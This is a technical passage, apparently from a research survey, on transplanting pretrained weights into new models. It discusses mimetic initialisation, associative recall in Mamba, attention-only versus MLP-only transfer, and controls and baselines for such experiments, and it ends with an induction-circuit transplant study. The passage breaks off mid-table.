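On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the formula raised a small model's accuracy from 86.7% to 91.4%. Copying the attention weights and position codes from a model pretrained on a much larger image collection gave 91.2%. For these parts of the network, the useful content of the pretrained weights therefore seems to have been a simple pattern rather than detailed knowledge. The comparison doesn't cover the MLPs, which the researchers neither copied nor changed.

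On ImageNet, a larger image benchmark, the formula added up to 4.1 percentage points under a simple training recipe but only about 0.5 under a more elaborate one. In the language models that Trockman and Kolter examined, the signs were often reversed, with a negative query-key product and a positive value-output product, and the gains in language modelling were smaller. A signature from one kind of model therefore needs checking before anyone uses it to find important layers in another.

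Trockman and Kolter (2026) extended the method to MLPs in *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*. They trained about 10,000 tiny image models and looked for statistical patterns across their MLP weights. The useful pattern was a small non-zero average in the first matrix. Adding it to random weights sped up early training, but most of the advantage later faded. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet, accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% without the change. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the initialisations for attention and convolution kept their advantage for longer. Most of the benefit found so far is therefore in the parts that move information between positions, which copying also requires.

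### Capacity or training?

The results with mimetic initialisation support the view that Mamba's trouble with copying comes largely from training. Work from 2025 and 2026 has defined the capacity limits more precisely and found more ways that training can fail even when the task is well within those limits.

Koren and colleagues worked out how a one-layer Mamba can solve associative recall. The convolution places each token next to the one before it. The layer then stores each value under the key that preceded it, and compares the stored keys with the current token. Their circuit uses one random-looking matrix for both keys and queries, so, like the Mamba formula, it relies on dot products being approximately preserved. In trained linear models, the layer did match the current token against the preceding ones, although the learned weights were more complicated than in their construction.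 When they removed the convolution from a minimal version, recall failed completely.

A search for useful layers that compares W_B directly with W_C could miss a layer well suited to recall. In this circuit, the two apply the shared matrix to different halves of the input, one holding the previous token and the other the current one, so a direct comparison would show no correlation. Layer 31's distinguishing features fit copying by position, and a layer that retrieves values by key may look different.

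For a one-layer model, Koren and colleagues estimate the chance of correct recall as

p ≈ Φ( √(N·D / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

where N is the state size, D is the width, F is the number of pairs, V is the vocabulary size and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 pairs, a vocabulary of 1,024 and a state size of 16, a model of width 64 should succeed about 97% of the time. Halving the width to 32 cuts that to about 61%. In general, N·D must grow in proportion to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary, and Koren and colleagues prove that no fixed-state model can do better than this kind of growth. They tested the relationship by training several seeds for each size and keeping the best one, because they wanted to know whether a solution exists, not how often training finds it. As *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*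 (2026) points out about its own proofs, results on what an architecture can represent don't establish what training will find.

Training often fails to find the solution. Okpekpe and Orvieto repeated an earlier comparison in which Mamba had seemed unable to handle recall over long sequences. With a finer search over learning rates, Mamba succeeded even when the sequence was much longer than the model was wide. They suggest that only a narrow range of learning rates works because decay shrinks the training signal from distant tokens. DeltaNet, which updates its state differently, was about as robust as a Transformer.

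Adding capacity can even make recall worse. In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026), recall in very small state space models improved as the state grew from 2 to 6 entries and then declined, probably because the larger models were harder to train. *StateX* (2025) describes a related problem with enlarging a model's state after pretraining. For Mamba-2, reinitializing the query and key weights (W_C and W_B) worked better than keeping the pretrained ones, so pretrained values aren't always the best starting point, at least once the state size has changed.

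Training also depends partly on luck. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, models either learned to find a pair among distractors or stayed near chance. Varying the distance between the pairs and the query raised the share of successful seeds from one in ten to seven in ten. With sequences of 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the distance increased on a fixed schedule, but all six succeeded when it increased only while the model remained accurate.

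Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, offer the most detailed explanation of how decay interferes with learning. In their task, each of P items has a usual label, but the context sometimes shows the opposite label, with probability ε. The model must give the label shown in the context. It can get most answers right by memorising the usual labels, but only retrieval from the context gets them all right. If α is the share of the relevant item that is left when the query arrives, then at the start of training

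growth of retrieval / growth of memorisation = P·α² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²)

The model therefore learns retrieval first when α exceeds roughly √((1 − 2ε)/P), which is about 0.09 for 100 items and ε = 0.1. If the relevant item is 50 steps back, the layer must keep about 95% of its state at each step to stay above this threshold. Even if the state has plenty of room, a model below the threshold memorises first, and the time it needs to move on to retrieval can grow exponentially with the distance.

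Tong and colleagues found the same pattern in larger experiments. With up to 512 pairs of eight-token keys and values, models that started with weak decay reached perfect accuracy, while those that started with strong decay never got beyond memorisation in the time available. They also changed the decay rates in pretrained Mamba models with 1.5 billion weights before fine-tuning the models to call software tools. Weaker decay led to moderately more correct calls and fewer calls to tools that didn't exist. Some of the best results came from decay weaker than the models had learned in pretraining, so a pretrained layer's decay rates are not necessarily the best for retrieval.

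But without decay, every irrelevant item stays in the state and adds noise. In Tong and colleagues' model, where each of ℓ items is a vector of d numbers, the error rate without decay is about Φ(−√(d/(ℓ − 1))). For d = 100, that is 2% with 26 items but 31% with 401. In their synthetic tasks, stronger decay therefore generalised better to long inputs if the relevant item was close to the end. An initialisation that makes copying easy to learn at one length may make it harder to extend to much longer inputs. *DAMI* (2026), a more recent initialisation for long-context retrieval, also adjusts decay, and leaves the starting weights for writing to the state to future work.

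Researchers still disagree about how much Mamba's recall depends on its convolution. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, found that Mamba performs induction through its short convolutions rather than its state space part. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, removing the convolution from a small Mamba-2 cut its recall of 32 pairs from 0.59 to 0.15, and tuning the learning rate raised it only to 0.17. Okpekpe and Orvieto, however, had found that a tuned one-layer Mamba lost almost no recall without its convolution. The small Mamba-2 had only about 29,000 weights, and the search covered just three learning rates, so it may have missed one that works. Arora and colleagues also found that Mamba could learn attention-like induction on a related task when they removed the convolutions. It may therefore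 be easier for Mamba to learn recall through the convolution, with the recurrence as an alternative.

On present evidence, training explains most failures on short strings and small sets of pairs, since the same architectures succeed after changes to their starting weights, learning rates or examples. As the number of items grows, capacity becomes the limit, whatever the initialisation. Length generalisation remains a weakness. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), Mamba-2 models trained to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens had little success at 150 tokens, and all scored zero at 200.

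## Choosing what to copy and what to compare it with

Trockman and colleagues copied whole Mamba layers. A Transformer layer comes apart more easily: experimenters can copy the attention weights without the MLP, or one head without its neighbours. A smaller part can locate an ability more precisely, but it also ends up among weights it has never worked with. If the recipient trains after the transplant, those weights can adapt, though the recipient may also learn the task without any help from the copied part. (Some transplants between closely related models skip this training and run into different problems.)

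### Attention-only and MLP-only transfer

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared the options in very small Transformers with two layers, four heads per layer and 16-number token vectors. They pretrained each donor on procedural data, which consists of meaningless sequences that follow a simple rule. One donor learned to copy random strings of up to 20 tokens. Others learned to drop repeated tokens from a string, track a stack (a list that adds and removes items only at one end), produce correctly nested brackets, or predict the next state of a cellular automaton (a row of cells that each update according to their neighbours).

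Each recipient received either all of a donor's weights, only the attention weights or only the MLP weights, with random weights elsewhere. The whole recipient then trained for 10,000 steps on a new task. One such task was associative recall with 30 key-value pairs, on which a recipient with no donor weights reached 11.3% accuracy. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of recall accuracy over ten seeds.

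| Donor's task | Full copy | Attention only | MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 18.8 ± 14.3 | 99.0 ± 1.7 | 7.0 ± 0.9 |
| Dropping repeats | 18.9 ± 26.6 | 88.9 ± 27.1 | 8.3 ± 0.7 |
| Stack | 55.2 ± 39.3 | 98.9 ± 0.8 | 7.1 ± 0.6 |
| Nested brackets | 98.3 ± 1.1 | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| Cellular automaton | 10.5 ± 0.5 | 11.6 ± 1.0 | 8.7 ± 1.0 |

With the copying donor, transferring only the attention weights beat the full copy by 80 percentage points. Attention weights that had learned to copy short strings prepared a new model to look up values by key, but something else in the donor interfered. Shinnick and colleagues attribute this to the MLPs, which they think hold mechanisms specific to the pretraining task. The embeddings could also be responsible, because the attention-only recipient had random embeddings while the full copy used the donor's. Where the two vocabularies didn't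 match, the full copy started every token from the donor's average token vector. Testing a recipient with the donor's attention and MLPs but random embeddings would distinguish between the two explanations.

The bracket donor shows the reverse pattern. Its full copy reached 98.3%, but copying either the attention weights or the MLPs alone was not enough. So even for a single task, the best unit to copy depends on what the donor learned.

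Averages can also hide failed runs. Runs that used attention from the donor that dropped repeats averaged 88.9%, with a standard deviation of 27.1. Nine runs at 97.5% and one at the untreated baseline would give almost exactly these figures, so the typical run may have done nearly as well as runs that used the copying donor.

Attention was usually the better part to copy. Shinnick and colleagues report one exception, reversed addition, in which the model adds two ten-digit numbers written backwards so that the carries run in reading order. On this task, MLP-only recipients beat attention-only ones for five of the six donors in the detailed comparison. But the MLP-only averages ranged from 64.0% to 74.4%, below the 76.4% average for untreated recipients, so copying the MLPs brought no visible benefit and only did less harm than copying attention. The clearest gains came from full copies, which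 scored 91.1% with the automaton donor.

Shinnick and colleagues also built a recipient from two donors, with attention weights from the one that dropped repeats and MLPs from the automaton one:

| Recipient | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Attention from the first donor only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| MLPs from the second donor only | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
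| Both | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

The joined recipient was the only one to do well on all four tasks. Most of its advantage came from the attention weights, and the MLPs made a large difference only on reversed addition. Even there, its 82.9% was not far above the untreated recipient's 76.4%, given standard deviations of 17 and 23 points. The automaton MLPs seem to have offset the harm from the copied attention. Repeating the test with MLPs from an unrelated donor would show whether this effect depended on anything the automaton donor had learned.

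*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 12-layer models trained on real text or code after the transplant. Attention-only transfer worked best for Java code without documentation, and MLP-only transfer worked best for English text. Full transfer worked best overall for documented code and for mathematics problems written in words.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, ran the reverse test in larger models. They pretrained donors on automata whose update rules are small random neural networks, re-drew some of the donors' weights at random, then trained the models on text or code. Re-drawing the attention weights hurt performance the most on both web text and code. Keeping the donor's MLPs and normalisation weights (which rescale the token vectors inside each layer) hurt performance on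 web text but made almost no difference on code. The pretrained models had 22 times as many heads with above-chance prefix matching as randomly initialised ones, so the attention weights may have helped partly through copying.

The two studies agree about code but seem to disagree about English text. This may be partly because Jiang and colleagues tested which parts were sufficient, while Lee and colleagues tested which were necessary. That doesn't explain why copied MLPs helped in one study and did harm in the other. The donors had learned different tasks and the models differed in size, and either difference could be the reason.

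### Copying single heads

Jiang and colleagues also copied individual heads, which they chose by how sharply each one attends. They measured sharpness by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the attention weight on position i. A low value means that the head concentrates on a few positions. In a recipient that had started from the stack donor and then trained on recall, five of the eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8, equivalent to an even spread over roughly two positions. The other three had about 3.0, equivalent to twenty.

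Copying only the three sharpest heads into a new recipient worked as well as copying all the attention weights, and sometimes better. Copying the three most diffuse heads gave about the same result as copying no attention weights. Both transplants moved the same number of heads from the same donor, so the amount copied can't explain the difference. Experiments on induction heads have also used randomly chosen heads as a control. However, the researchers picked the sharp heads after training on recall, so the choice used information from the task.

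Sharp attention alone doesn't produce the benefit, since a head can attend sharply to the wrong position. When Jiang and colleagues trained an untreated recipient with a penalty that pushed three of its heads towards an entropy of 0.8, it did much worse than one with the copied heads.

### Fitting a part to its new surroundings

A copied part may fail because the recipient doesn't give it the input it needs. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Transformers that classify sequences. In self-pretraining, a model first learns to fill in hidden parts of its training inputs, then learns the labels for the same inputs. Coser and colleagues copied parts of self-pretrained donors into recipients, then trained the recipients on the labels. In the two tasks below, the model reads an image as a sequence. In PathFinder,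 it must decide whether a path connects two points.

| Copied parts | CIFAR-10 accuracy | PathFinder accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.503 | 0.672 |
| Attention | 0.532 | 0.686 |
| Attention, normalisation | 0.515 | 0.677 |
| Attention, embeddings | 0.578 | 0.709 |
| Attention, normalisation, embeddings | 0.714 | 0.781 |
| MLPs, normalisation, embeddings | 0.495 | 0.669 |
| Everything | 0.721 | 0.850 |

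Copying the attention weights alone helped little, but copying them together with the normalisation weights and embeddings worked almost as well as copying all the weights on CIFAR-10. If the embeddings or normalisation change, the same attention weights produce a different attention map. This alters the input to the next layer, and the errors build up.

This build-up can't happen in a one-layer model. There, copying only the query and key matrices raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 0.486 to 0.607, slightly above the 0.603 of a full copy. Copying everything except those two matrices gave 0.502. The matrices had learned to make positions attend mostly to their neighbours, using fixed position codes that were the same in the donor and the recipient.

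When an attention-only transplant fails in a deeper model, the attention weights may still be useful. The bracket donor's attention could be an example, since it did not help recall when copied alone, but the full copy succeeded.

Donor and recipient may also differ in shape. Trinh, Menghani and Vee (2025), in *GUIDE*, used a donor with 4.2 billion weights, 36 layers and token vectors of 3,072 numbers. Their smaller recipient had 400 million weights, 23 layers and vectors of 960 numbers, and the larger had a billion weights, 25 layers and vectors of 1,728. Their method fits the donor's embeddings and first layer into the recipient in four steps:

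1. Find the directions in which the donor's embeddings vary most, as many as the recipient's vectors have entries, and collect them in a matrix M.
2. Multiply the donor's embeddings by M to get shorter embeddings for the recipient.
3. Multiply the first layer's query, key and value matrices by the transpose of M, so that the layer in effect reads an approximate reconstruction of the donor's embeddings.
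4. Shrink the layer's remaining dimensions by keeping evenly spaced rows and columns.

All other weights started out random. Each recipient was then trained on about 20 billion tokens of web text. The table gives its perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) and, in brackets, how much it closed the gap between the untreated recipient and the donor.

| Copied parts | 400 million weights | 1 billion weights |
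|---|---|---|
| None | 15.92 | 13.38 |
| Embeddings | 14.45 (23%) | 12.87 (14%) |
| Embeddings and first layer | 14.25 (27%) | 12.44 (25%) |
| Embeddings and eight layers | 14.51 (22%) | 12.63 (20%) |
| Embeddings and the first N layers | 15.50 (7%) | 14.04 (−17%) |

N is the number of layers in the recipient, so the last row shows the result of filling every layer from the donor. In the larger recipient, this was worse than starting from random weights. An older method, which keeps evenly spaced entries and doesn't compress the embeddings, did equally badly with the first N layers (−1% and −19%). With a single layer, the older method closed 23% and 25% of the gap, almost as much as GUIDE, so copying few layers seems to matter more than the compression.

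The first copied layer has an advantage because the method reconstructs its input. The method doesn't translate that layer's output, but only selects evenly spaced entries from it, so a second copied layer would receive vectors unlike those it had in the donor. Position may matter too. When the first N layers are copied, the last layer of the 23-layer recipient comes from the middle of the donor, where 13 more layers would have processed its output before the model made a prediction.

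### The share of gain recovered

A raw accuracy doesn't show how much of the donor's benefit a copied part carries. For this, experimenters can calculate

share of gain recovered = (recipient − baseline) / (full donor − baseline)

Here "recipient" is the score after copying the part, "baseline" is the score of an untreated model, and "full donor" is the score of a model that starts with all the donor's weights. All three models train on the same task for the same time. The formula also works for loss and perplexity, where lower is better, because the signs cancel.

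In Coser and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, copying attention alone raised the score from 0.503 to 0.532, which is 13% of the full gain (0.503 to 0.721). Copying the normalisation weights and embeddings as well recovered 97% of the gain. On PathFinder, the shares were 8% and 61%.

The shares of separate parts don't have to add up to 100%, because how much a part contributes depends on what else the recipient has received. On CIFAR-10, adding the embeddings to the attention weights raised the share by 21 points. Adding the normalisation weights instead lowered it by 8 points, but adding both raised it by 84.

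The ratio is also misleading when the full copy gains little or does harm. In Shinnick and colleagues' recall task, the full copy of the copying donor gained 7.5 points and attention alone gained 87.7, a ratio of about 1,170%. On reversed addition, the same donor's full copy scored 42.7% and its attention-only version 45.2%, both far below the untreated model's 76.4%. The ratio is still 93%, because it divides one drop in score by another. Reports should include the three raw scores and their spread across seeds, and use the ratio only when the full copy's gain is well above the noise.

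GUIDE's percentages use a different denominator because Trinh and colleagues compare the recipient with the finished donor, which is several times larger and was trained on about five times as much text. Their 27% therefore isn't comparable with the shares from Coser and colleagues' models.

### Why the training budget matters

The same transplant can recover all of the gain or none of it, depending on when training stops. Suppose string-level copying accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% after 2,000 steps in a full copy, after 3,000 in a model with one copied part, and after 8,000 in a model with nothing copied. The share recovered is 0% after 2,500 steps and 100% after 5,000. After 10,000 steps all three models score 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero.

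Experimenters therefore need to fix the number of steps before they see the results, and report it. A full learning curve is better. Yu and Guth (2026) avoid choosing a stopping point in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* by fitting an S-shaped curve to training accuracy and using its steepest point as the learning time. They measure the benefit of the copied weights by how many fewer epochs the model takes to learn.

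Early gains can also disappear with more training. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on brackets or automata, then trained them on natural text. The synthetic data helped when 50 or 100 million tokens of text followed, but the advantage disappeared by a billion. An experiment at only one of these budgets would not have shown this change.

Experimenters also have to decide whether to count the computing used to train the donor. They can ignore it when locating an ability, because the donor already exists, but they have to include it when claiming that copying saves computing. When Stern and colleagues gave every method the same total computing budget, synthetic pretraining never beat using the whole budget on natural text. But Jiang and colleagues reached the untreated model's loss on web text with 55% of the text, plus a trivial amount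 of procedural data. The two studies used different synthetic data and training recipes, so the disagreement is unresolved.

### Weight size and arrangement

Pretraining usually changes the size of the weights, which can speed up learning even if the weights contain nothing useful. The training signal passes back through each layer's weights, so larger weights in one layer can cause larger updates in the layers before it.

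Yu and Guth tested this in a small image network with six convolutional layers and a fully connected last layer. They pretrained it to memorise one set of random labels, then trained it on another. After a warm-up of about five epochs, each further epoch of pretraining shortened the later training by about one epoch, even though knowing the first set of labels doesn't help in guessing the second.

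To find the source of the benefit, they kept the pretrained weights of either the last layer or the convolutional layers and reset the rest. Each version preserved a substantial part of the benefit. During pretraining, the norm of the last layer (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) had grown 23.7-fold, while that of the convolutional layers had grown by only 14%. Scaling the weights back to their starting norm entirely removed the benefit from the last layer but hardly affected the benefit from the convolutional layers.

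The test needs only one scaling factor per layer, but its results are harder to interpret in attention layers. In Yu and Guth's network, a normalisation step after each convolution cancels any rescaling of its weights. Ordinary attention has no such step after the dot products, so shrinking the query and key matrices makes the attention map flatter. A transplant that fails after rescaling may therefore have lost its sharp attention as well as its larger weights.

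Shinnick and colleagues randomly shuffled the copied weights within each layer, which destroys their arrangement but keeps the same values and therefore the same scale. They used the best donor and unit for each task. The last column applies the share formula, with the intact transplant in place of the full donor.

| Task | Untreated | Shuffled | Intact | Share kept after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
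| Recall | 11.3 | 17.2 | 98.9 | 7% |
| Addition | 59.1 | 61.0 | 87.8 | 7% |
| Reversed addition | 76.4 | 82.9 | 90.1 | 47% |
| Sorting | 82.7 | 94.2 | 98.7 | 72% |
| Next word in simple stories | 40.2 | 41.1 | 41.6 | 64% |

For recall, nearly all of the benefit depended on how the weights were arranged. For sorting, most of the benefit remained after shuffling, so a random network with the right distribution of weight values would have done almost as well. The 47% for reversed addition is unreliable because accuracy after shuffling varied by 23.5 points between seeds.

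Adding random noise to the weights is a weaker test, because noise also makes the weights larger and can do damage of its own. As Shinnick and colleagues increased the noise, recall fell from 98.6% to 50.8% and then to 32.9%. But on sorting, the strongest noise reduced accuracy to 37.9%, far below the untreated model's 82.7%. A drop under noise therefore doesn't prove that the original weights held anything useful.

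Jiang and colleagues added a control at an earlier stage by training donors on shuffled procedural sequences, which contained the same tokens but no rule to learn. Recipients of layers from these donors reached only 10.3% on recall, about the same as untreated recipients, which rules out a general benefit from any prior training. The equivalent for a copying experiment is a donor trained on strings whose second half is unrelated to the first.

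### Keeping one property at a time

Even if shuffling removes the benefit, the useful structure may still be simple. Yu and Guth looked for a simpler description of their convolutional weights. Any weight matrix W can be written as

W = U S Vᵀ

where S is a list of strengths (the spectrum) and U and V hold directions in the layer's output and input. If the layer has n output units, the covariance of its weights is

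C = (1/n) Wᵀ W = V (S²/n) Vᵀ

which depends on S and V but not on U. It describes which input directions the layer responds to, and how strongly, but leaves out how the individual units divide up that work.

Keeping the pretrained S and V while resetting U preserved part of the benefit, but keeping only U preserved none. With little pretraining, the covariance alone did better than the full convolutional weights, but with more pretraining its benefit levelled off while theirs continued to grow. Yu and Guth also realigned each layer with the altered output of the layer before it, which was important for preserving the benefit.

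Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested more properties in nine image networks trained on ImageNet and four versions trained on smaller image sets. They measured how well a linear formula could reconstruct a layer's input from its output, scored from 0 to 1 as the share of variance explained. They did this for pretrained and random layers, then for random layers given one pretrained property at a time, without training any recipients.

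In ResNet50, one of the nine ImageNet networks, pretrained and random layers differed in score by only 0.003 on average, but individual properties had larger effects in opposite directions. Copying the pretrained directions U and V into random layers raised the score by 0.035, while copying the spectrum lowered it by 0.021 and matching how often units were active lowered it by 0.022. No single property explained the difference between pretrained and random layers across all the networks. In five of the nine ImageNet networks, one property accounted for at least half of the difference (by squared differences), but it wasn't the same property in all five.

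If copying only the donor's spectrum into a recipient brings no benefit, the spectrum could still matter in combination with other properties. Getting the whole benefit from the spectrum alone is easier to interpret, because it means the donor's other properties aren't necessary for it.

Shuffling each set of layer 31's weights separately could test whether slow forgetting alone explains that layer's lead in the Mamba experiment. This would keep the same decay rates but destroy the correlation between W_B and W_C.

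### A better-tuned baseline

The comparisons so far test weakened versions of the transplant. A stronger baseline is just as important, since a transplant can look useful only because the model without it had a poor start.

Stern and colleagues first reproduced the benefit of automaton pretraining that Lee and colleagues had reported, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity with the original starting weights. The transplant hadn't included token embeddings, so both models started with random ones. When Stern and colleagues reduced the scale of these embeddings from 1 to 0.02, both models improved, but the one without copied layers improved more, and the gap closed. The copied layers seem to have partly made up for a bad choice of scale that a small change to the settings could fix.

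Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that shrinks weights during training) separately for each method. In their experiments, automaton pretraining also did better than a form of mimetic initialisation based on simple weight statistics. Their largest model, with three billion weights, was trained on 98 billion tokens and gained about 6%. Stern and colleagues found no such benefit in a model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens, but they counted the synthetic data towards the training budget and used different starting weights. It is unknown whether the largest model would still show a gain with smaller starting embeddings.

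Changing the architecture can also strengthen the baseline. Coser and colleagues added a learned preference for certain distances to the attention scores of an untreated model. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 0.501 to 0.594, which is 42% of the gain from self-pretraining. Some of what the donor had learned was therefore a tendency to attend to nearby positions. On PathFinder, no alternative raised the untreated model above 0.679, while self-pretraining reached 0.851, so the donor had learned something these simple changes did not provide.

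A baseline can also do worse because its training is unstable. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, the models trained without GUIDE had several sudden jumps in loss, while those trained with it had no large ones. Part of GUIDE's advantage may therefore come from steadier training. Training a model without GUIDE at a lower learning rate would help to test this.

Easier training and learned structure are not always competing explanations. Coser and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that training on labels can miss a useful attention pattern altogether. Their model averages its outputs over all positions before predicting the label. It starts with uniform attention, and a small change towards the pattern alters where each position looks. If every position still receives the same total attention, the average doesn't change, so the label loss has zero slope in that direction:

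L′(0) = 0

The loss for filling in hidden inputs depends on each position separately, so it generally has a nonzero gradient there. A donor trained on this loss can learn the pattern, and a layer copied from it can give the recipient structure that makes the labels easier to learn. A strong baseline can test whether a change that takes less compute would have made training equally easy.

The table matches each comparison with the explanation it addresses, assuming the same training budget throughout.

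| Comparison | Result needed | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated recipient | Transplant does better | The recipient would have learned equally well alone |
| Random part of equal size from the same donor | Transplant does better | Any pretrained part of that size would help |
| Donor trained on data without the rule | Transplant does better | Any earlier training would help |
| Copied weights at their starting norm | Benefit remains | Larger weights speed up learning |
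| Shuffled copied weights | Benefit disappears | The distribution of weight values is enough |
| Only the spectrum or covariance copied | Transplant does better | That property is enough by itself |
| Untreated recipient with tuned starting weights and learning rate | Transplant does better | The baseline had a poor start |

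## Transplanting and rebuilding a copying circuit in a Transformer

In a November 2026 study, Fittschen and colleagues used both transplants and re-drawing to test one induction circuit in a small Transformer. They also rebuilt the circuit by hand, without copying any of the donor's weights. They measured the benefit in ordinary language modelling rather than on the copying task, so their results show how much a copying circuit helps a new model learn English.

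### A donor without its vocabulary

All the models in the study have 127 million weights and 12 layers, with 12 attention heads per layer. The main donor trained on 100 million words of English web text. Fittschen and colleagues discarded its token embeddings, output matrix and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). They gave the remaining layers a new tokenizer and random embeddings, and trained the resulting model on English text that the donor had not seen. Any benefit from the donor must therefore come from its layers.

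The baseline started from random weights and trained on the same text. Each configuration ran with three seeds, and changing the seed also changed the tokenizer. Training used the learning rate that suited the baseline best, so any bias favoured the baseline.

The design follows *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), in which Hu, Petty and colleagues trained models on artificial languages before natural text. Their best results came from Shuffle-Dyck, a language of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket but pairs of different types may cross, as in "([)]". After a short period of training on Shuffle-Dyck, a one-billion-parameter model needed a third fewer tokens in total to reach its usual loss on web text. Fittschen and colleagues compared Shuffle-Dyck donors with donors trained on English, German, Turkish, or English with each word replaced by a part-of-speech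 tag.

After 10 million words of further training on English, the best English donor lowered perplexity by 45% compared with the baseline. The best German and Turkish donors lowered it by 35% and 37%, the best part-of-speech donor by 20% and the best Shuffle-Dyck donor by 11%. Since German and Turkish donors gave most of the gain that English donors did, knowledge of English can't be its main source. But donors that had seen only a million words of English, German or Turkish raised perplexity 24% to 51% above the baseline after 10 or 30 million words of further training, and nobody has explained why.

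### Where the induction heads form

Fittschen and colleagues tracked induction heads during training with the repeated-random-token test. The English donor's advantage rose to about 30% while only the model with the donor's layers had induction heads. It then narrowed between about 15 and 30 million words, as the baseline formed its own. These figures differ from the 45% above because they come from partway through longer runs. The part-of-speech donor showed the same pattern, with a peak of about 17%. The Shuffle-Dyck donor's benefit must have another source, because that donor had no induction heads and its advantage peaked at about 15% after 4 to 5 million words, before any model in that comparison had formed them.

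The donor also determines where the induction heads end up. The table compares three runs from each set of starting weights, which differ in their embeddings, tokenizers and data order. The correlation is between the induction scores of all 144 heads in one run and those in another.

| Starting weights | Positions with an induction head in at least one run | Positions shared by all three runs | Correlation between runs |
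|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Shuffle-Dyck donor | 19 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Part-of-speech donor | 5 | 4 | 0.97 |
| English donor | 4 | 3 | 0.97 |

The runs from random weights all started with the same layers, yet they formed their induction heads in entirely different places. With the English and part-of-speech donors, the shared heads were already present in the donor. Further training therefore reused the donor's circuit instead of building a new one elsewhere.

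Hu and colleagues had already found that heads from the first stage remain in use. After training a model on Shuffle-Dyck, they identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for that language. They then trained the full model on natural text and removed the other half. The model did better with the selected half than with a random half or the removed half, though not as well as with all its heads. The test doesn't show what the remaining heads do, and Fittschen and colleagues' results suggest they may not be induction heads.

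This persistence is compatible with Stern and colleagues' finding that models began to lose their skill at brackets, automata or code as soon as training switched to natural text. A model can lose its skill at an earlier task and still keep a circuit that the new task also uses. English text constantly repeats names and phrases, so induction heads remain useful for predicting it.

### Transplanting and re-drawing the circuit

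The timing and the stable positions are only correlational evidence that the circuit causes the benefit. To test this directly, Fittschen and colleagues transplanted parts of the English donor into an otherwise randomly initialized recipient. In the reverse test, they kept the full donor but replaced the same parts with new random weights. They then trained both kinds of model on 30 million words.

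The circuit consists of layer 0 (the first layer), two previous-token heads in layers 1 and 4, and four induction heads in layers 4, 5, 7 and 8. The table shows how much of the donor's gain over the baseline each model achieved.

| Parts | Gain when transplanted (%) | Gain left after re-drawing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14 | 30 |
| Both previous-token heads | 31 | 87 |
| All four induction heads | 19 | 71 |
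| These six heads together | 15 | 59 |
| Six random heads | −12 | 97 |
| Layer 0 with both previous-token heads | 64 | 28 |
| Layer 0 with all four induction heads | 39 | 14 |
| Layer 0 with all six circuit heads | 79 | 6 |
| Layer 0 with six random heads | 37 | 28 |
| Full donor | 100 | 0 |

The donor's perplexity is 70.9, roughly 17.5 points better than the baseline's 88.4. Transplanting the whole circuit recovers 79% of that gain, which works out to a perplexity near 75. Re-drawing the circuit in the donor leaves 6% of the gain, or a perplexity near 87.

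The random heads come from the same layers as the circuit heads, so both sets have the same number of pretrained weights. Adding the random heads to layer 0 raises the share from 14% to 37%, while adding the circuit heads raises it to 79%. So some of the benefit comes from having more pretrained heads of any kind, but much more comes from having the six circuit heads.

The transplant includes all of layer 0, with its twelve heads and its MLP, as well as six later heads, so it is less selective than "six heads" suggests. It copies 9.7 million weights, or 7.7% of the model. The six later heads account for only about 1.2 million of these, under 1% of the model. The experimenters didn't test which parts of layer 0 the recipient could do without.

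Small differences in the table may be noise. In a companion experiment with the same training budget, the three baseline runs ended between 86.0 and 92.4, a range of more than a third of the donor's gain. The recipients with little of the circuit may vary almost as much. The differences between 14%, 15% and 19% are therefore not reliable, and the −12% for random heads may not reflect real harm. The difference between 79% and 37% is much larger.

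### Why the shares don't add up

Layer 0 alone recovers 14% and the six heads alone recover 15%. Together they recover 79%, more than the 29% expected if their contributions were independent. Re-drawing layer 0 removes 70% of the gain and re-drawing the six heads removes 41%, but re-drawing both removes 94%, less than the sum of 111%.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this kind of result with logic gates. Activation patching replaces a component's output during one run with its output from another run. Suppose a result requires two components, A and B. Restoring A in a broken network does nothing while B is broken, but breaking A in a working network destroys the result. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings back the whole result, while breaking only one does nothing.

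Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, also consider parts whose contributions sum, and prove which relations each direction of testing can fully identify. The table applies the same logic to transplants and re-drawing.

| Relation between two parts | Transplanting one | Re-drawing one |
|---|---|---|
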